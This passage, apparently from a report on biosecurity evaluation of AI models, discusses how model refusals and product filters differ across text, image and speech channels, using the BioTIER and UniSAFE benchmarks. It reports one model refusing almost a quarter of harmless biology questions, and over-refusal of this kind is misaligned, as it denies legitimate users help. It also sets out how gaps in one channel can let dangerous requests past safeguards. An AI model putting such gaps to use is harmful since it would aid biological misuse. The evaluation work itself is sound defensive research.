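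Evaluators should measure both the model's refusals and the product's filters because they can fail in different channels. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of typed harmful requests but can't process speech, and the model refuses 60% of the requests that reach it in either channel. The product stops 92% of typed requests (80% plus 60% of the remaining 20%) and 60% of spoken ones. The 32-point difference comes entirely from the filter, so retraining the model to refuse more spoken requests wouldn't fix the cause.

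Outside testers usually can't switch the filter off, so they see how the model itself responds only to requests that the filter lets through. Those may be the less obviously harmful ones, which would make the model seem worse at refusing than it is. Developers can test with the filter on and off, and should publish both results.

A model may also have different filters on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major deployment of a model. It also recommends breaking results down by type of biological risk and reporting false alarms on harmless requests. Adding a breakdown by input channel would be a small extension.

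Filters can also change quickly. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on dangerous biological requests in spring 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of its refusals came from the system in spring, but almost all did in July. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. An evaluator who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on text in spring and images in July could have found a 28-point difference unrelated to the channel.

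### The choice of judge

*UniSAFE* also compares channels directly. For one pair of tasks, Lee and colleagues presented the same instruction either as typed text or as text on a white image. Three AI models judged the answers, and GPT-5's harmful-answer rates depended more on the judge than on the channel.

| Judge | Typed instruction | Image of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 2.9 |
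| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.3 | 9.9 |

One judge rates GPT-5 slightly safer with typed text, while the other two rate it slightly safer with images. Lee and colleagues conclude that any of the three judges would be reliable, because all three rank models and tasks in nearly the same order and agree closely with people. That conclusion holds for large differences between models, but not for a difference of a point or two between channels. Evaluators should use the same judges for every channel and check that the difference goes in the same direction for each judge.

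Lee and colleagues detected model-level refusals by searching for stock phrases in the first 20 characters of an answer. They checked by hand that the phrases covered all the refusals in their data. The method might miss refusals in another test, especially if a model explains its concerns before declining.

### Grading biological requests by risk

BioTIER, developed at SecureBio, is a good starting point for testing biological requests across channels because it groups requests by how dangerous they are. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 typed requests, and each had to pass three rounds of review.

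| Set | Requests | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general users, and only specially vetted biosecurity evaluators |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The middle set covers legitimate research with notable potential for misuse. The last set includes 60 harmless questions close to the boundary, on subjects such as virology and the history of weapons programmes.

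This grading would help evaluators interpret differences between channels. If a model refused fewer requests when they were sent as images, evaluators could see whether the change affected the most dangerous requests or only those that a verified scientist may ask. They could use the harmless set to check whether the model was also refusing ordinary biology requests. Of 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the first two sets, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless set.

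Results should also be reported by theme. For the four models that refused the most, one theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests they answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name for safety reasons. A similar weakness could exist in only one channel and hardly change that channel's average.

### Converting BioTIER to other channels

BioTIER doesn't yet include images, though Marshall and colleagues plan to add them. Showing the typed requests as pictures of text or reading them aloud would be fairly easy and would leave their risk grades unchanged. Replacing a written description with a photo would be much harder. The photo might reveal details that make the request more dangerous, or omit the detail that made it dangerous, so experts would have to grade the request again. Some themes, such as evading regulations, have no obvious visual equivalent.

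When the image generator refused to make a picture for a *UniSAFE* scenario, Lee and colleagues discarded the scenario. This is practical, but it could distort the results by removing scenarios that another model has already refused. Real laboratory photos would avoid this problem and be more realistic.

Each dangerous request would also need to be paired with a similar but harmless one. The Related Biology set isn't matched to the dangerous requests in this way, and its questions are generally shorter and more conceptual, so a model could partly separate the two groups by length and style. BioTIER already labels requests by characteristics such as detail, practicality and the skill they imply, which would help experts write closer matches.

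Evaluators would need to check whether the tested model understood the request, so that vague answers caused by a misread photo don't count as refusals. Three AI models grade the answers, and evaluators could give them the same typed version of the question for every channel, so that the graders' ability to read images wouldn't affect the score. An expert would have to write that version for requests built around a photo.

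Marshall and colleagues run each request ten times. At that rate, 542 requests in four channels would produce 21,680 responses per model, and twins for the 398 dangerous requests would add 15,920. A smaller first test could present the 249 most dangerous requests and their twins as text, pictures of text and speech. If a model answered none of the 249 in a channel, its true rate of answering such requests in that channel could still be as high as 1.2%.
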